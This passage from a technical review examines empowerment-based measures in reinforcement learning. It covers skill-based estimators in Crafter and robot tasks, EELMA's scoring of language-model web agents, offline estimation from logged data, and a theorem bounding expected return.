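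High-empowerment states and decision states can also differ when the horizon is shorter. An agent at a fork of three long, narrow corridors can reach 16 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 4 bits. In the middle of a large hall at the end of one corridor, it has 5.93 bits, as on an open grid. An empowerment map would rank the hall above the fork, even though skills for reaching different corridors would diverge at the fork.

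Finally, two agents in the same building could have the same map of potential empowerment but different decision states, because decision states depend on the skills and on where they start.

### Hierarchical agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on hierarchical agents, which choose subgoals at one level and actions at another, still often starts from bottleneck states. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes them as states that many successful attempts pass through and unsuccessful ones seldom do, with doorways as the standard example. That definition requires a task, because no attempt counts as successful without one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* notes that most algorithms for finding bottlenecks begin with a graph of states. Such a graph is hard to build for agents that see only part of their surroundings and don't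 know the dynamics, and Modhe and colleagues had presented IR-VIC as an alternative for these agents.

*DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the empowerment half of the approach but has no penalty on how much a skill influences each action. It uses empowerment to steer a hierarchical agent towards states where it has a lot of control, in worlds where actions take effect after random delays. The agent learns which variables affect which others, and how long the effects take. It then builds policies for subgoals it can control, such as having wood, and uses them to discover further subgoals. In the paper's tests on versions of Minecraft and MiniGrid, the agent clearly outperformed the alternatives.

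*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) cites InfoBot and simplifies states and actions using rate-distortion theory, which studies how much accuracy is lost when information is limited.

Researchers are also still studying where goals come from. In *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, Murphy (2026) points out that his general design for an agent, published a year earlier, assumed that goals came from outside the agent. He combines that design with a framework in which the agent decides which goal to pursue and when to regard it as finished, and extends the framework to agents that can't observe everything. The agent in VIC already made both decisions in 2016, since it draws its own skill and has an action for ending it.

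## Crafter, a ball and building blocks: learned skills as a measure of a state

A learned set of skills gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the state where the skills start. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues therefore call such a set a probe of that state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* turns this idea into an algorithm called SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"). One policy learns skills, and each state gets a score that reflects how easy the skills are to tell apart. Another policy learns to reach high-scoring states. Ji and colleagues tested SEE on a simulated robot ant, a robot gripper and the survival game Crafter.

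### Enlarging the region that skills can reach

Skills that stay close to the start reveal little about what a state offers. Levy, Rammohan and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Empowerment*, had earlier enlarged the region by using goals as skills. Each skill Z is a displacement that the agent draws at random from a box around its starting position s₀ and tries to achieve in n steps. The agent maximises

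H(Z | s₀) + average of log N(s₀ + Z; S_n, σ₀),

where N is a bell curve centred on the final state S_n, with a fixed spread σ₀. The first term increases with the size of the box, and the second falls when the agent misses its goals. The box therefore grows only as far as the agent can reliably reach.

Levy and colleagues then stacked several such policies. Each higher level acts by choosing a goal from the box of the level below. If every level makes up to ten choices, three levels cover up to 1,000 steps instead of ten. In their largest task, a simulated ant learned to reach goals anywhere in an area of 800 × 800 units, which could take over 13 minutes of walking. They compare this with areas of 30 × 30 and 4 × 4 in earlier work on skills. At equal precision, expanding the area from 30 × 30 to 800 × 800 would add about 9.5 bits.

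The method needs a model of the dynamics and only works where boxes can cover the reachable states, so it can't be used with images. It also measures something different from an empowerment map, because the agent learned how much it could do from its starting states but did not look for better states.

### Two policies in one episode

Most skill-learning methods start every episode in roughly the same state, so their skills measure only that state. SEE divides each episode between two policies:

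1. The potential policy, which looks for empowered states, runs for 100 steps. The state where it stops is the switch state s₀.
2. The agent draws a skill z at random and follows it for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in Crafter.
3. A classifier learns to identify the skill from the starting state and a later state.
4. The skill policy learns to make its skills easier for the classifier to identify.
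5. The potential policy learns to reach states with high scores. A state's score is the average value of eight random skills started there.

The skills thus provide the potential policy's reward, while the potential policy determines where the agent practises its skills.

### The skill classifier

A skill is a vector z of length one, with two components for the ant, nine for the gripper and sixteen in Crafter. A neural network φ converts each state into a vector with the same number of components. The classifier's raw score for a skill is

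f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1,

where s₊ is a later state. If φ were simply the ant's position, the skill pointing north-east would score highest when the ant ended up far to the north-east of its starting point.

The network is trained contrastively. For each state pair in a batch, it learns to pick out the skill that produced the pair from all the skills in the batch. With perfect training, subtracting a normalising term from f gives log [p(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)], which measures how much the later state raises the probability of that skill. The average of this quantity over skills and later states is the mutual information between them.

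The agent estimates the normalising term from the true skill and 1,023 random ones. This caps the result at log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, however much control a state offers.

### From the classifier to a score for the state

Let q(z | s₀, s₊) be the probability that the classifier gives to the true skill. The value of a skill at its starting state is the discounted average

V(s₀, z) = (1 − γ) × average of Σ γᵏ log [q(z | s₀, s_k+1) / p(z)],

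where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Averaged over skills, V is a variational lower bound on the skills' effective empowerment, and therefore on the potential empowerment of s₀.

In the earlier T-junction example with two skills, steps in the corridor contribute zero, and each step in an arm contributes log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit before discounting. At the junction, the next step takes the agent into an arm, so the score is 1 bit. If the agent starts d steps before the junction, the score is γᵈ bits. With γ = 0.95, the value used in Crafter, the score is 0.95 bits one step away and 0.60 bits ten steps away. The score rises along the whole corridor, so the potential policy has a slope to follow. With a fixed horizon of five steps instead, the score would be zero until the agent was close to the junction.

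Following an argument by Gregor and colleagues, Ji and colleagues show that under ideal conditions, training can only improve the skills. A perfectly fitted classifier makes the bound equal to the true mutual information. Improving the skills while that classifier stays fixed can't lower the bound, and refitting the classifier to the new skills can only raise it. Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly. V is also a network's prediction, so it can be too high.

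The normalising term discourages exploration, so SEE ignores it for the first 30% of training, phases it in over the next 50%, and applies it fully only in the last 20%. Until the term is fully applied, the scores are not lower bounds on empowerment.

### Where the agents went

The four settings differ in the variables that the classifier can see, and therefore in what counts as a different outcome.

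| Setting | Variables that count | Training steps | Where the potential policy went | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including joint angles and the positions of the ant and a ball | 500 million | The middle of the arena | Walked away in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | 500 million | The ball | Kicked or dribbled the ball in different directions |
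| BuilderBench | The positions of three cubes | 100 million | Behind the cubes | Knocked the cubes in different directions |
| Crafter | 12 inventory items | 2 billion | States with materials and tools | Mined, crafted and built |

For the robots, Ji and her co-authors measured how far the agent was from the centre, the ball or the cubes after the first 100 steps, and how far the skills then moved the ant, the ball or the cubes. They averaged each result over 128 evaluation episodes and trained SEE with five random seeds.

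The baselines were Latent-GCE, run with five seeds, and Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method, run with three. Both measure control using fixed action sequences. In the Ant setting, neither method's agent moved much. In AntSoccer, the 2015 method's agent stayed mostly still, while the Latent-GCE agent sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the agent can do less with it. In BuilderBench, both agents disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them.

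The comparison with the 2015 method is less informative than it looks. The researchers wrote their own version because no public code existed. This version failed to find the empowered states even for a pendulum and a ball in a box. It also used a horizon of only 30 steps, compared with 100 for Latent-GCE, because it was unstable. Latent-GCE passed both of these simple tests, so its failure with the robots is better evidence that the older approach does not scale.

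### Seven or eight achievements in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights monsters in a new random world each episode. The game records 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron.

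SEE used Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition, and chooses among 17 actions. The table compares its achievements with those of other players. The figures for random actions and human experts come from the original Crafter.

| Player | Achievements per episode |
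|---|---|
| Random actions | About 2 |
| Best earlier agent without reward, after 1 billion steps | About 5.5 |
| SEE, after 1 billion steps | 7 to 8 |
| Human experts | About 14 |
| Standard agent rewarded for achievements, after 1 billion steps | About 20 |

The figure of 5.5 is for C-TeC, a curiosity method from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026). C-TeC rewards an agent for actions that leave its future hard to predict, within the range of states it has already visited. Its reward includes the uncertainty about the future state given the current state and action, whereas empowerment subtracts this kind of uncertainty.

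SEE's lead does not isolate the effect of rewarding control instead of curiosity. To train its classifier in Crafter, SEE also copies switch states and runs extra skills from them. This adds 0.9 simulator steps for every counted step, so a billion counted steps involve about 1.9 billion simulator steps. A billion counted steps is also only halfway through the full run, when the weight on the normalising term has reached 0.4, so the agent was not yet maximising a valid bound on empowerment. Neither Latent-GCE nor the 2015 method was run in Crafter, so the comparison includes no other empowerment method.

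The total also combines what both policies achieved. In one episode shown in the paper, the potential policy collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword. From that state, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, defeated an enemy or slept and woke up. The agent could do many more things after the first 100 steps than before, which is the kind of change the score should detect.

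### Tools, shelter and survival

A table changes which inventories the agent can produce, although it does not count as an inventory item itself. Suppose an agent has two pieces of wood and each wooden tool requires one. Next to a table, it can keep the wood or make a pickaxe, a sword or both, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits. Without a table, it can make neither tool. The table is therefore salient for the same reason as the key in the gridworlds.

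Early in training, the agent surrounded itself with plants and tables, which Ji and her co-authors describe as building a house for defence against enemies at night. They show one example in detail and selected episodes from the other four seeds, but don't report how often the agent did this or whether it kept the agent alive. The behaviour may have a simpler explanation. Placing a plant or a table uses up an inventory item, so an agent that varies its inventory will place many objects whether or not it needs a wall. Running the same agent without enemies would help distinguish the two explanations.

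Agents that don't seek empowerment can also learn to shelter. Hafner found that an agent trained on Crafter's reward for 50 million steps hid in caves and closed the entrances with stones.

The agent also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Its health is not among the variables that count, but survival matters indirectly because a dead agent can't change its inventory. The researchers trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. This agent learned to survive but not to craft anything complex.

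### What happened when parts were removed

Ji and her co-authors trained several altered versions of SEE, with three seeds each.

In one version, the agent no longer switched policies within an episode. It followed the potential policy in a quarter of episodes and practised skills from the usual starting state in the rest. It learned reasonable skills there, but the potential policy did not reliably reach the centre of the arena or the cubes and collected few achievements in Crafter. This supports the algorithm's main idea, since skills practised in one place are a poor guide to the control available elsewhere.

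Another version replaced the difference φ(s₊) − φ(s₀) with a network that could combine the two states in any way. In the Ant setting, its estimated empowerment was higher but its behaviour was worse. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the original. A flexible classifier can identify skills from tiny differences, so the agent can earn a high score while barely moving. SEE also adds random noise to the robots' states when training the classifier, so that very small movements do not help it identify skills.

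In the robot settings, SEE trains the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere within a skill, because a classifier trained only on pairs starting at switch states memorised those states. In Crafter, restricting the pairs to those starting points produced many achievements, but the estimated empowerment collapsed.

Changing the normalising term also showed that an agent can do well in Crafter without a valid estimate of empowerment. Without the term, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, its best result, but its scores no longer gave a bound on empowerment. With the term at full strength from the start, it unlocked far fewer. The achievement count alone therefore can't show that the estimate found the right states.

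### The designers chose which variables count

The restrictions in the table apply only to the classifier. The policies still receive the full observation, so the ant can see its own legs even when only the ball's position counts. But the restriction determines much of the result, because it gives zero empowerment to any state from which the agent can't affect the ball. A successful algorithm must therefore go to the ball, or to the cubes when only their positions count. These two settings test whether SEE can maximise empowerment with a complicated robot, but they provide little evidence that empowerment identifies important objects by itself.

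The two ant settings use the same robot and arena. The skills moved the ant around when all 42 variables counted, and moved the ball when only the ball counted. The agent's destinations are harder to compare, because the ball starts at the centre in AntSoccer and only 1.5 metres beyond it in Ant. An agent that went to the middle for the open space would end up close to the ball in either case. A layout with the ball in a corner would distinguish attraction to the open space from attraction to the ball.

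In Crafter, the variables the designers chose for the agent to control also overlap with the achievements used to test it. The inventory has six materials and six tools, and obtaining each of these 12 items is an achievement. Placing a stone, a table, a furnace or a plant uses up an item and is also an achievement, so 16 of the 22 achievements directly change the variables the agent was trying to control. Ji and her co-authors describe the achievement count as independent of the mutual information, but only its calculation is independent, because most achievements reward changes to those same variables.

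C-TeC can use the same kind of prior knowledge. Mohamed and colleagues tested it on robots both with the full state and with only a few chosen variables, such as a cube's position. They don't mention restricting the state this way for Crafter, so part of SEE's lead may come from telling the agent to attend to its inventory.

In Crafter, the designers specified that the inventory mattered, but the agent still had to discover that a table, a furnace and staying alive would help it control the inventory.

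### Why not let every variable count?

Ji and colleagues thought the restriction was necessary because an agent can gain empowerment by controlling variables that don't matter. In Crafter, they did not want it to seek precise control over its health, hunger or thirst, because that would include learning to harm itself. An agent that could bring its health to any level from one to the maximum of nine would have log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of control, more than the agent choosing among four inventories next to a table. The problem is worse in continuous spaces, where empowerment can be unlimited if there is no noise.

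Empowerment can't solve this problem by choosing its own variables. For any set of skills, adding a variable Y to the observation X can't reduce the mutual information:

I(Z; X, Y) ≥ I(Z; X).

An observer who sees both can always ignore Y. The same holds for the maximum over all skills, so an agent that selected variables by empowerment would have no reason to leave out its health.

Levy and colleagues, in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, let the agent learn its representation and skills together instead of choosing variables by hand. This can remove noise that the agent does not control, but it would not remove health, which the agent does control, unless something else penalized that information.

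### Which representations are worth having

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose a separate measure for this choice. Their "representational empowerment" is the mutual information between the changes an agent makes to its model of the world and the models that result. In the version used in their experiments, two models count as different only if they let the agent achieve different goals, so adding detail that makes no new goal achievable does not increase the measure.

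The measure was tested in a game about flasks whose properties affect one another. At each step, a player chooses to see a property on a scale of two, four or eight levels, then changes one flask. Finer scales show more detail but are noisier. The 70 human players chose the medium scale 43% of the time, the fine scale 38% and the coarse scale 19%. Representational empowerment best predicted their choice of scale, while ordinary empowerment better predicted which flask and property they would change.

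In simulations, Dai and colleagues varied which scale was most reliable. An agent using ordinary empowerment always preferred the finest scale, because more levels mean more distinguishable outcomes. An agent using representational empowerment chose the medium scale in 63% of decisions when the medium scale was most reliable, and the fine scale in 97% when the fine scale was most reliable. When the coarse scale was most reliable, it still chose the fine scale 91% of the time, because it had 1,000 observations and could average out the noise. With only 20 observations, it chose the coarse scale 59% of the time.

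The two measures worked best together. When the agent used representational empowerment to choose the scale and ordinary empowerment to choose the intervention, its accuracy at recovering causal links in new tasks was 0.70 out of 1. With ordinary empowerment alone, it was 0.12, lower than the 0.37 for random choices.

This approach replaces the list of variables with a list of goals, so someone still has to specify what matters. In a further experiment, a language model proposed goals for agents in gridworlds, and the agents kept only concepts that helped achieve them. In one new environment, the agent had to place objects next to one another. The language model had never proposed a goal about two objects, so the concept "next to" had never helped achieve a goal, and the agent succeeded less than 15% of the time. In Crafter, the 22 achievements could serve as the list of goals, but the agent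 would then be using knowledge of the task to choose its variables.

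## Language-model agents and recorded data: estimating control from logs

SEE trained skills for up to two billion steps in Crafter while it learned to score states. On a live website or a real robot, that much trial and error would be slow and sometimes risky, but agents there leave logs. Two recent methods estimate empowerment from such logs. EELMA measures the effective empowerment of language-model agents in their recorded runs. The other method is designed to recover potential empowerment from data collected by an unknown policy.

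### Scoring text with a contrastive estimator

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced EELMA to assess agents without having to write a test for every ability. The score for taking action a in state s is

E(s, a) = average of log₂ [p(s₊ | s, a) / p(s₊ | s)],

where s₊ is a later state of the same run, drawn with a discount factor as before. The score is high if knowing the action makes the later states much easier to predict. Averaging over the actions the agent takes in s gives the score of the state, and averaging over states gives the score of the agent.

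States and actions are both text, and the same state can appear in many wordings, so counting how often one text follows another doesn't work. EELMA learns the two probabilities' ratio instead:

1. A pretrained embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a small network compresses the vector to 32 numbers.
2. One encoder, φ, processes the current state, either alone or together with the action. Another, ψ, processes the later state.
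3. Training raises the dot product of φ and ψ when the later state really followed, and lowers it for later states from other runs. Ji and colleagues trained SEE's skill classifier in a similar way.
4. After training, the dot product with the action approximates log [p(s₊ | s, a) / p(s₊)], and the one without it approximates log [p(s₊ | s) / p(s₊)], each up to a constant. Subtracting the second from the first gives the score, with a small bias if the constants differ.

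The estimator comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which uses the same difference to reward an assistant for helping a person stay in control.

Estimates from logs can overstate how much an action controls the outcome. Suppose an agent has an errand in either the left or the right wing of a building, and the state's text doesn't mention the errand. A first step to the left then predicts that the agent will end up in the left wing, mostly because the step reveals where the errand is. The agent could have turned back at any time, but EELMA would attribute the effect of all the later steps to the first one.

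### Two games with known answers

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on games small enough that every transition could be counted. In a 5 × 5 grid, a GPT-4o-mini agent had to reach random cells. Its empowerment was lowest when fixed boxes enclosed it, higher when they left a route open, and highest when it could push the boxes.

The other game was Tower of Hanoi with four disks on three rods, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. States with the disks spread out scored higher than states with all of them on one rod. This follows from the rules, since a single stack allows two legal moves and every other arrangement allows three. In both games, legal moves also scored higher than illegal ones, which change nothing.

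EELMA's estimates typically differed from the counts by 0.056 bits in the grid, where the average score was about 0.13 bits, and by 0.158 bits in Tower of Hanoi, where the average was about 0.30 bits. These errors are large compared with the averages. The estimates still correlated strongly with the counts across states, but EELMA could easily misrank two states with similar scores.

The paper gives conflicting results for states that a language model had reworded. In one table, the typical error for Tower of Hanoi is only 0.127 bits. In an appendix, the average estimate falls to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. If both cover the same states, the typical error must be at least 0.27 bits, the gap between the averages. The appendix describes EELMA as only partly robust to rewording.

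Scores in the games also depend heavily on the agent. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step but kept the rules and available moves the same, average empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a 4 × 4 grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi.

### Average control and success on the web

WebArena is a set of self-contained websites, modelled on real ones, where agents carry out tasks such as finding a product's price range. Song and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, models from 2024 and 2025 that completed between 5% and 17% of the tasks. They compared each agent's average empowerment with its discounted reward, which is higher for faster solutions. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites and no correlation on the fourth, an online shop.

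The paper's raw numbers give the same correlations and also allow a comparison with the plain share of tasks completed. Each value in the table covers the three models.

| Site | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shop | −0.11 | −0.99 |

With three points, a correlation as strong as 0.94 would arise by chance more than one time in five. GPT-4o accounts for most of the agreement because it had the highest empowerment on every site and solved tasks quickly. On Reddit and shop administration, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o but took more steps. Song and colleagues suggest that the shop's tasks depend on reasoning about prices, and that control over the website therefore doesn't limit success there.

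The paper's revised version adds a fourth model and pools all 16 combinations of model and site. Empowerment's rank correlation with discounted reward across these combinations is 0.39. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the correlation is 0.71 across six combinations. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Empowerment did better than five simpler measures, such as the variety of states visited, whose correlations on WebArena ranged from −0.38 to 0.16.

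Even a perfect correlation would not show that high-scoring states are subgoals. The correlation uses only each agent's average score, so shuffling an agent's scores among its states would not change it. The theory behind the comparison is also about averages. It gives a lower bound on average reward in terms of average empowerment, under assumptions that include randomly drawn goals and an agent that can reach every state.

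### The login as a high-scoring moment

The evidence about individual moments comes mainly from one case. Song and colleagues changed the shop administration site so that the agent had to log in with a username and password found on another page. They expected the login to score high on empowerment because it opens up the rest of the site. GPT-4o with a memory of one step completed the login in 137 of 182 runs.

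| What the agent typed | Number of entries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct username | 458 | 0.448 bits |
| Wrong username | 22 | 0.170 bits |
| Correct password | 244 | 0.210 bits |
| Wrong password | 265 | −0.152 bits |

Correct passwords clearly scored higher than wrong ones. The difference between correct and wrong usernames could be due to chance, because there were only 22 wrong usernames. But correct usernames scored about twice as high as correct passwords, even though the agent gets in only after entering the password. Wrong passwords scored below zero, which is impossible for the true score, so that estimate is off by at least 0.15 bits, an error equal to most of the score for correct passwords.

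The researchers chose the login in advance and then looked up its score. They did not list the highest-scoring moments across all runs and compare them with an independent list of key steps. The test therefore shows that one known gateway scored high, but not how many high-scoring moments were unimportant or how many other key steps scored low.

Newer benchmarks could supply such a list. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate computers. Its annotators divide each task into subgoals that can be checked separately and record which steps advance them. A reviewer judges each run independently before seeing the annotators' work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) follows an agent's progress without annotators by tracking the meaning of each website's state.

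A deeper problem is that the score compares an action with the agent's own habits. Suppose a login page has only two possible outcomes, getting in or staying out, which lead to entirely different states. The agent could bring about either, so the page's potential empowerment is always 1 bit.

| How often the agent enters the correct password | Score of the correct password | Score of the login page |
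|---|---|---|
| Never | No data | 0 bits |
| 1 time in 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Always | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The login page gets the same score whether an agent always logs in or never does. Effective empowerment is therefore poor at identifying the steps that a competent agent takes every time. Rare successes do stand out in the scores for single actions, which suits Song and colleagues' aim of monitoring agents for unexpected gains in access.

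### From recorded behaviour to the most an agent could do

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, aim to measure potential empowerment instead. They look for a set of 50 equally likely skills that maximises I(Z; S₊ | s), which can be at most log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. But nobody ever ran these skills. The log contains only single transitions from s to s′ under an action a, with no record of what the agent intended.

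The solution is to learn each skill's state occupancy from a recursive formula:

p_z(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ × average of p_z(s₊ | s′).

A skill's future combines the current state, with weight 1 − γ, and the future of the next state, with weight γ. Suppose one recorded run contains a step from state 1 to state 2, and another contains a step from state 2 to state 3, where the agent then stays. With γ = 0.5, a skill that takes both steps has probability 1 of stopping in state 3 if it starts there, 0.5 if it starts in state 2 and 0.25 if it starts in state 1. These probabilities can be calculated even if no recorded run goes all the way from state 1 to state 3.

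Training then improves the estimated occupancies and the skills together. Each skill shifts towards actions that make its future easier to tell apart from the other skills' futures, but it is penalized for moving away from the recorded actions. After a million updates, the mutual information between the skill and its predicted future is the estimate of potential empowerment.

As with the pendulum, a perfectly precise agent would have nearly the same empowerment everywhere, so Garg and colleagues add noise to the actions. Varying the noise a thousandfold hardly changed the estimate in the ant's maze, possibly because the model also treats every future as a bell curve of fixed width in the network's internal representation. This blurs neighbouring futures however much noise is added. If so, the values in bits partly depend on the chosen width.

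### What the offline estimator ranks highest

The data come from *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from unlabelled recordings. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the maze data: "navigate" contains long runs towards random goals, "stitch" contains short segments, and "explore" covers much ground but very inefficiently. For the robot arm, scripted controllers produced the "play" and "noisy" data, with more random variation in "noisy".

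Garg and colleagues also tested whether the estimate helps an agent explore. They froze it and used it to give a new agent a bonus in tasks that otherwise rewarded only reaching a goal. The table shows where the estimate was high or low and which data made the bonus useful.

| Environment | High estimate | Low estimate | Bonus improved on the standard agent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | The two corridor junctions | Dead ends and corners | Navigate and stitch, but not explore |
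| Point in a maze with teleporters | Away from teleporter entrances | Teleporter entrances, which lead to random exits | Stitch, but not navigate |
| Ant with a ball | Right around the ball | Places from which the ball has rolled out of reach | Neither navigate nor stitch |
| Robot arm with a cube | Gripper at the cube | Cube held in the air | Play and noisy |

The junctions and the ball look like good subgoals. The cube result resembles the taxi task, where the passenger's square had high empowerment but picking the passenger up lowered it. Garg and colleagues explain that the arm has fewer options while holding the cube because it must keep its gripper closed. The recordings may also contribute to the drop, because if the arm nearly always placed a cube after lifting it, the penalty would pull every skill towards doing the same.

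This assessment is visual, as it was for the taxi. Garg and colleagues compared the maps with what they expected from the layout, because nobody can calculate the true values in these continuous environments. They did not count how many top-ranked states were junctions, or test the method in a small gridworld where exact values are available.

They compared the maps with four existing estimators adapted to recorded data. The one based on EELMA's contrastive approach showed the coarse trends but was noisy. Another, which also learns skills, gave almost every state the maximum value, and the remaining two produced no usable map. Three of the four measure the control exerted by the recorded actions, so they would differ from a map of potential empowerment even if they worked perfectly.

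For the exploration bonus, Garg and colleagues trained a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere in a run, before or after the current step. An agent that has passed a peak in empowerment, such as a junction, doesn't lose any of the bonus by moving on, so the bonus gives it no reason to stay there.

In learning curves over five random seeds, agents with this bonus learned faster or performed better than the standard agent on five of the nine combinations of task and data, and did about as well on the other four. The bonus did not help with the ball, even though the ball stood out clearly on the map. Garg and colleagues also chose the best of three weights for the bonus on each combination, which favours the bonus because the standard agent had no weight to choose. No agent received a similar bonus for reaching arbitrary states, so the experiment can't show whether these particular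 peaks matter or whether a bonus for reaching other states would help as much.

### Doors that nobody opened

GPT-4o-mini also attempted the 182 tasks behind the login but never logged in, so its runs contain no evidence that a login page leads to other pages. An estimator trained only on those runs would have no basis for giving a high score to that page, which stood out in GPT-4o's runs.

No method can fully solve this problem. Suppose a robot passes a closed door a thousand times without trying the handle. Its log would be identical whether the door opened onto a large hall or was painted on the wall, so any estimator would give the same answer in both buildings. Researchers on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, call this issue coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the field's central challenge, because data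 contain no information about what to do in states that the recorded policy never visited. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), without enough coverage even strong assumptions about the learner can't guarantee efficient learning. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field often deals with counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Computing potential empowerment requires answering such questions for every available action.

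The two methods differ in how far they can go beyond the log. In this example, every recorded run through a crossing either enters from the west and leaves to the east, or enters from the south and leaves to the north. The crossing also has a closed door that no run opened. The table gives the empowerment of an agent starting in the west, counting only which exit it takes.

| Basis of the estimate | Exits found | Empowerment |
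|---|---|---|
| Complete recorded runs, as in EELMA | East | 0 bits |
| Recombined single steps, as in the offline estimator | East and north | 1 bit |
| Everything the agent could do | East, north and the door | 1.58 bits |

Song and colleagues treat the zero as correct because they want to know how much control an agent has in practice, and GPT-4o-mini had no access to the site behind the login. To make the recorded behaviour more varied, they had language models write additional random goals for the web agents. This helps with pages that an agent could visit but had no reason to, though not with pages it can't reach.

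Garg and colleagues rely on recombining steps and on keeping the penalty for unrecorded actions small. An experiment with the ant and the ball shows how sensitive the map can be to the penalty weight. In the "stitch" data, the ant nearly always dribbled when near the ball. With a weight of 0.001, the map peaked at the ball. With 0.01, all the skills dribbled there, so their futures became indistinguishable and the map had a hole at the ball instead of a peak. The "navigate" data contain more varied behaviour near the ball and gave good maps over a much wider range of weights.

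Without the penalty, the skills would drift towards actions whose consequences are not in the networks' training data, so the networks' predictions would be unreliable. Garg and colleagues found that the penalty's weight generally has to lie within a range of about a factor of ten. They recognised the hole as an error because they knew that the ball mattered, which someone looking for salient states in an unfamiliar environment would not know. The average estimate also collapsed at a weight of 0.01, which is a useful warning sign, but choosing the weight with the highest estimate would favour skills that exploit the networks' prediction errors.

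The ant's log at least contained the ball and one way of using it. Neither paper tests the harder case by deleting every use of a known gateway from the data and checking what happens to the gateway's score. A new agent could discover such a gateway, but Garg and colleagues keep their estimate fixed once the agent starts exploring. If the agent opens a door that no recorded run had opened, its bonus for the rooms behind that door still comes from a network trained without them.

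## Environments where empowerment and reward disagree

The AI Empowerment Hypothesis suggests that an agent that does not yet know its task should wait where empowerment is high, but Salge and colleagues left open when this would help with a "later to be specified task". In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues partly answer this question by proving that empowerment guarantees a certain level of return if the environment has finitely many states and the reward treats all of them alike. They also construct environments where the most empowered state is a poor place to wait.

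### A guaranteed return in finite environments

Suppose an agent waits in state s₀ with a fixed set of skills, and someone then announces a reward r(s) for every state. In the theorem, these rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance |S|, the number of states. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected return. Averaged over all the rewards that could have been announced, it earns

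J(s₀) = average over r of [max over z of Σ p(s | s₀, z) r(s)],

where p(s | s₀, z) is the skill's state occupancy. An agent with a single skill would have J = 0, because its rewards are negative as often as positive. J therefore measures what the agent gains from having a choice.

Each state's reward variance grows with the number of states so that dividing the same environment more finely gives the same result. If a state with a reward variance of 2 is split into two half-states with a variance of 4 each, a skill that divides its time evenly between them has the same spread of returns as before.

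Theorem 4.3 states that

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)),

with c ≈ 0.80 and the mutual information in nats. The agent can therefore expect a return of at least about half the mutual information. This holds for any set of skills. For the best set, the mutual information is the potential empowerment of s₀.

The proof compares each skill's occupancy, p(s | s₀, z), with the average occupancy over all skills, p(s | s₀). Let d_z² = |S| Σ [p(s | s₀, z) − p(s | s₀)]², and let D be the root mean square of d_z over the skills.

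1. Skills that are far apart give a high return. The best skill earns at least as much as skill z and at least as much as the average of the set, so it earns at least the larger of these two returns. The larger of x and y is (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2. Both returns average zero over the possible rewards, which leaves half the average gap between them. The gap is normally distributed with standard deviation d_z, so its average size is d_z√(2/π). Hence J ≥ d_z/√(2π) for every skill, and J ≥ D/√(2π).
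2. High mutual information requires skills that are far apart. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the probabilities of the skills after and before an observer sees the final state. A KL divergence is at most ln(1 + χ²), where χ² averages the squared relative changes in those probabilities, and ln(1 + x) is at most c√x. Summing over the final states with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives I ≤ cD.

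Combining the two steps gives J ≥ D/√(2π) ≥ I/(c√(2π)).

The guarantee is weak when there are many skills. If an agent can reach either of two targets with certainty, J is 0.80 and the bound is 0.34. With 100 such targets, J is 25.1 and the bound is only 2.3. (Both calculations leave out the time spent in the starting state.) Ji and colleagues saw the same trend in small test environments, and found that the bound tightens as skills reach their own targets more reliably.

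### Two certain targets or three uncertain ones

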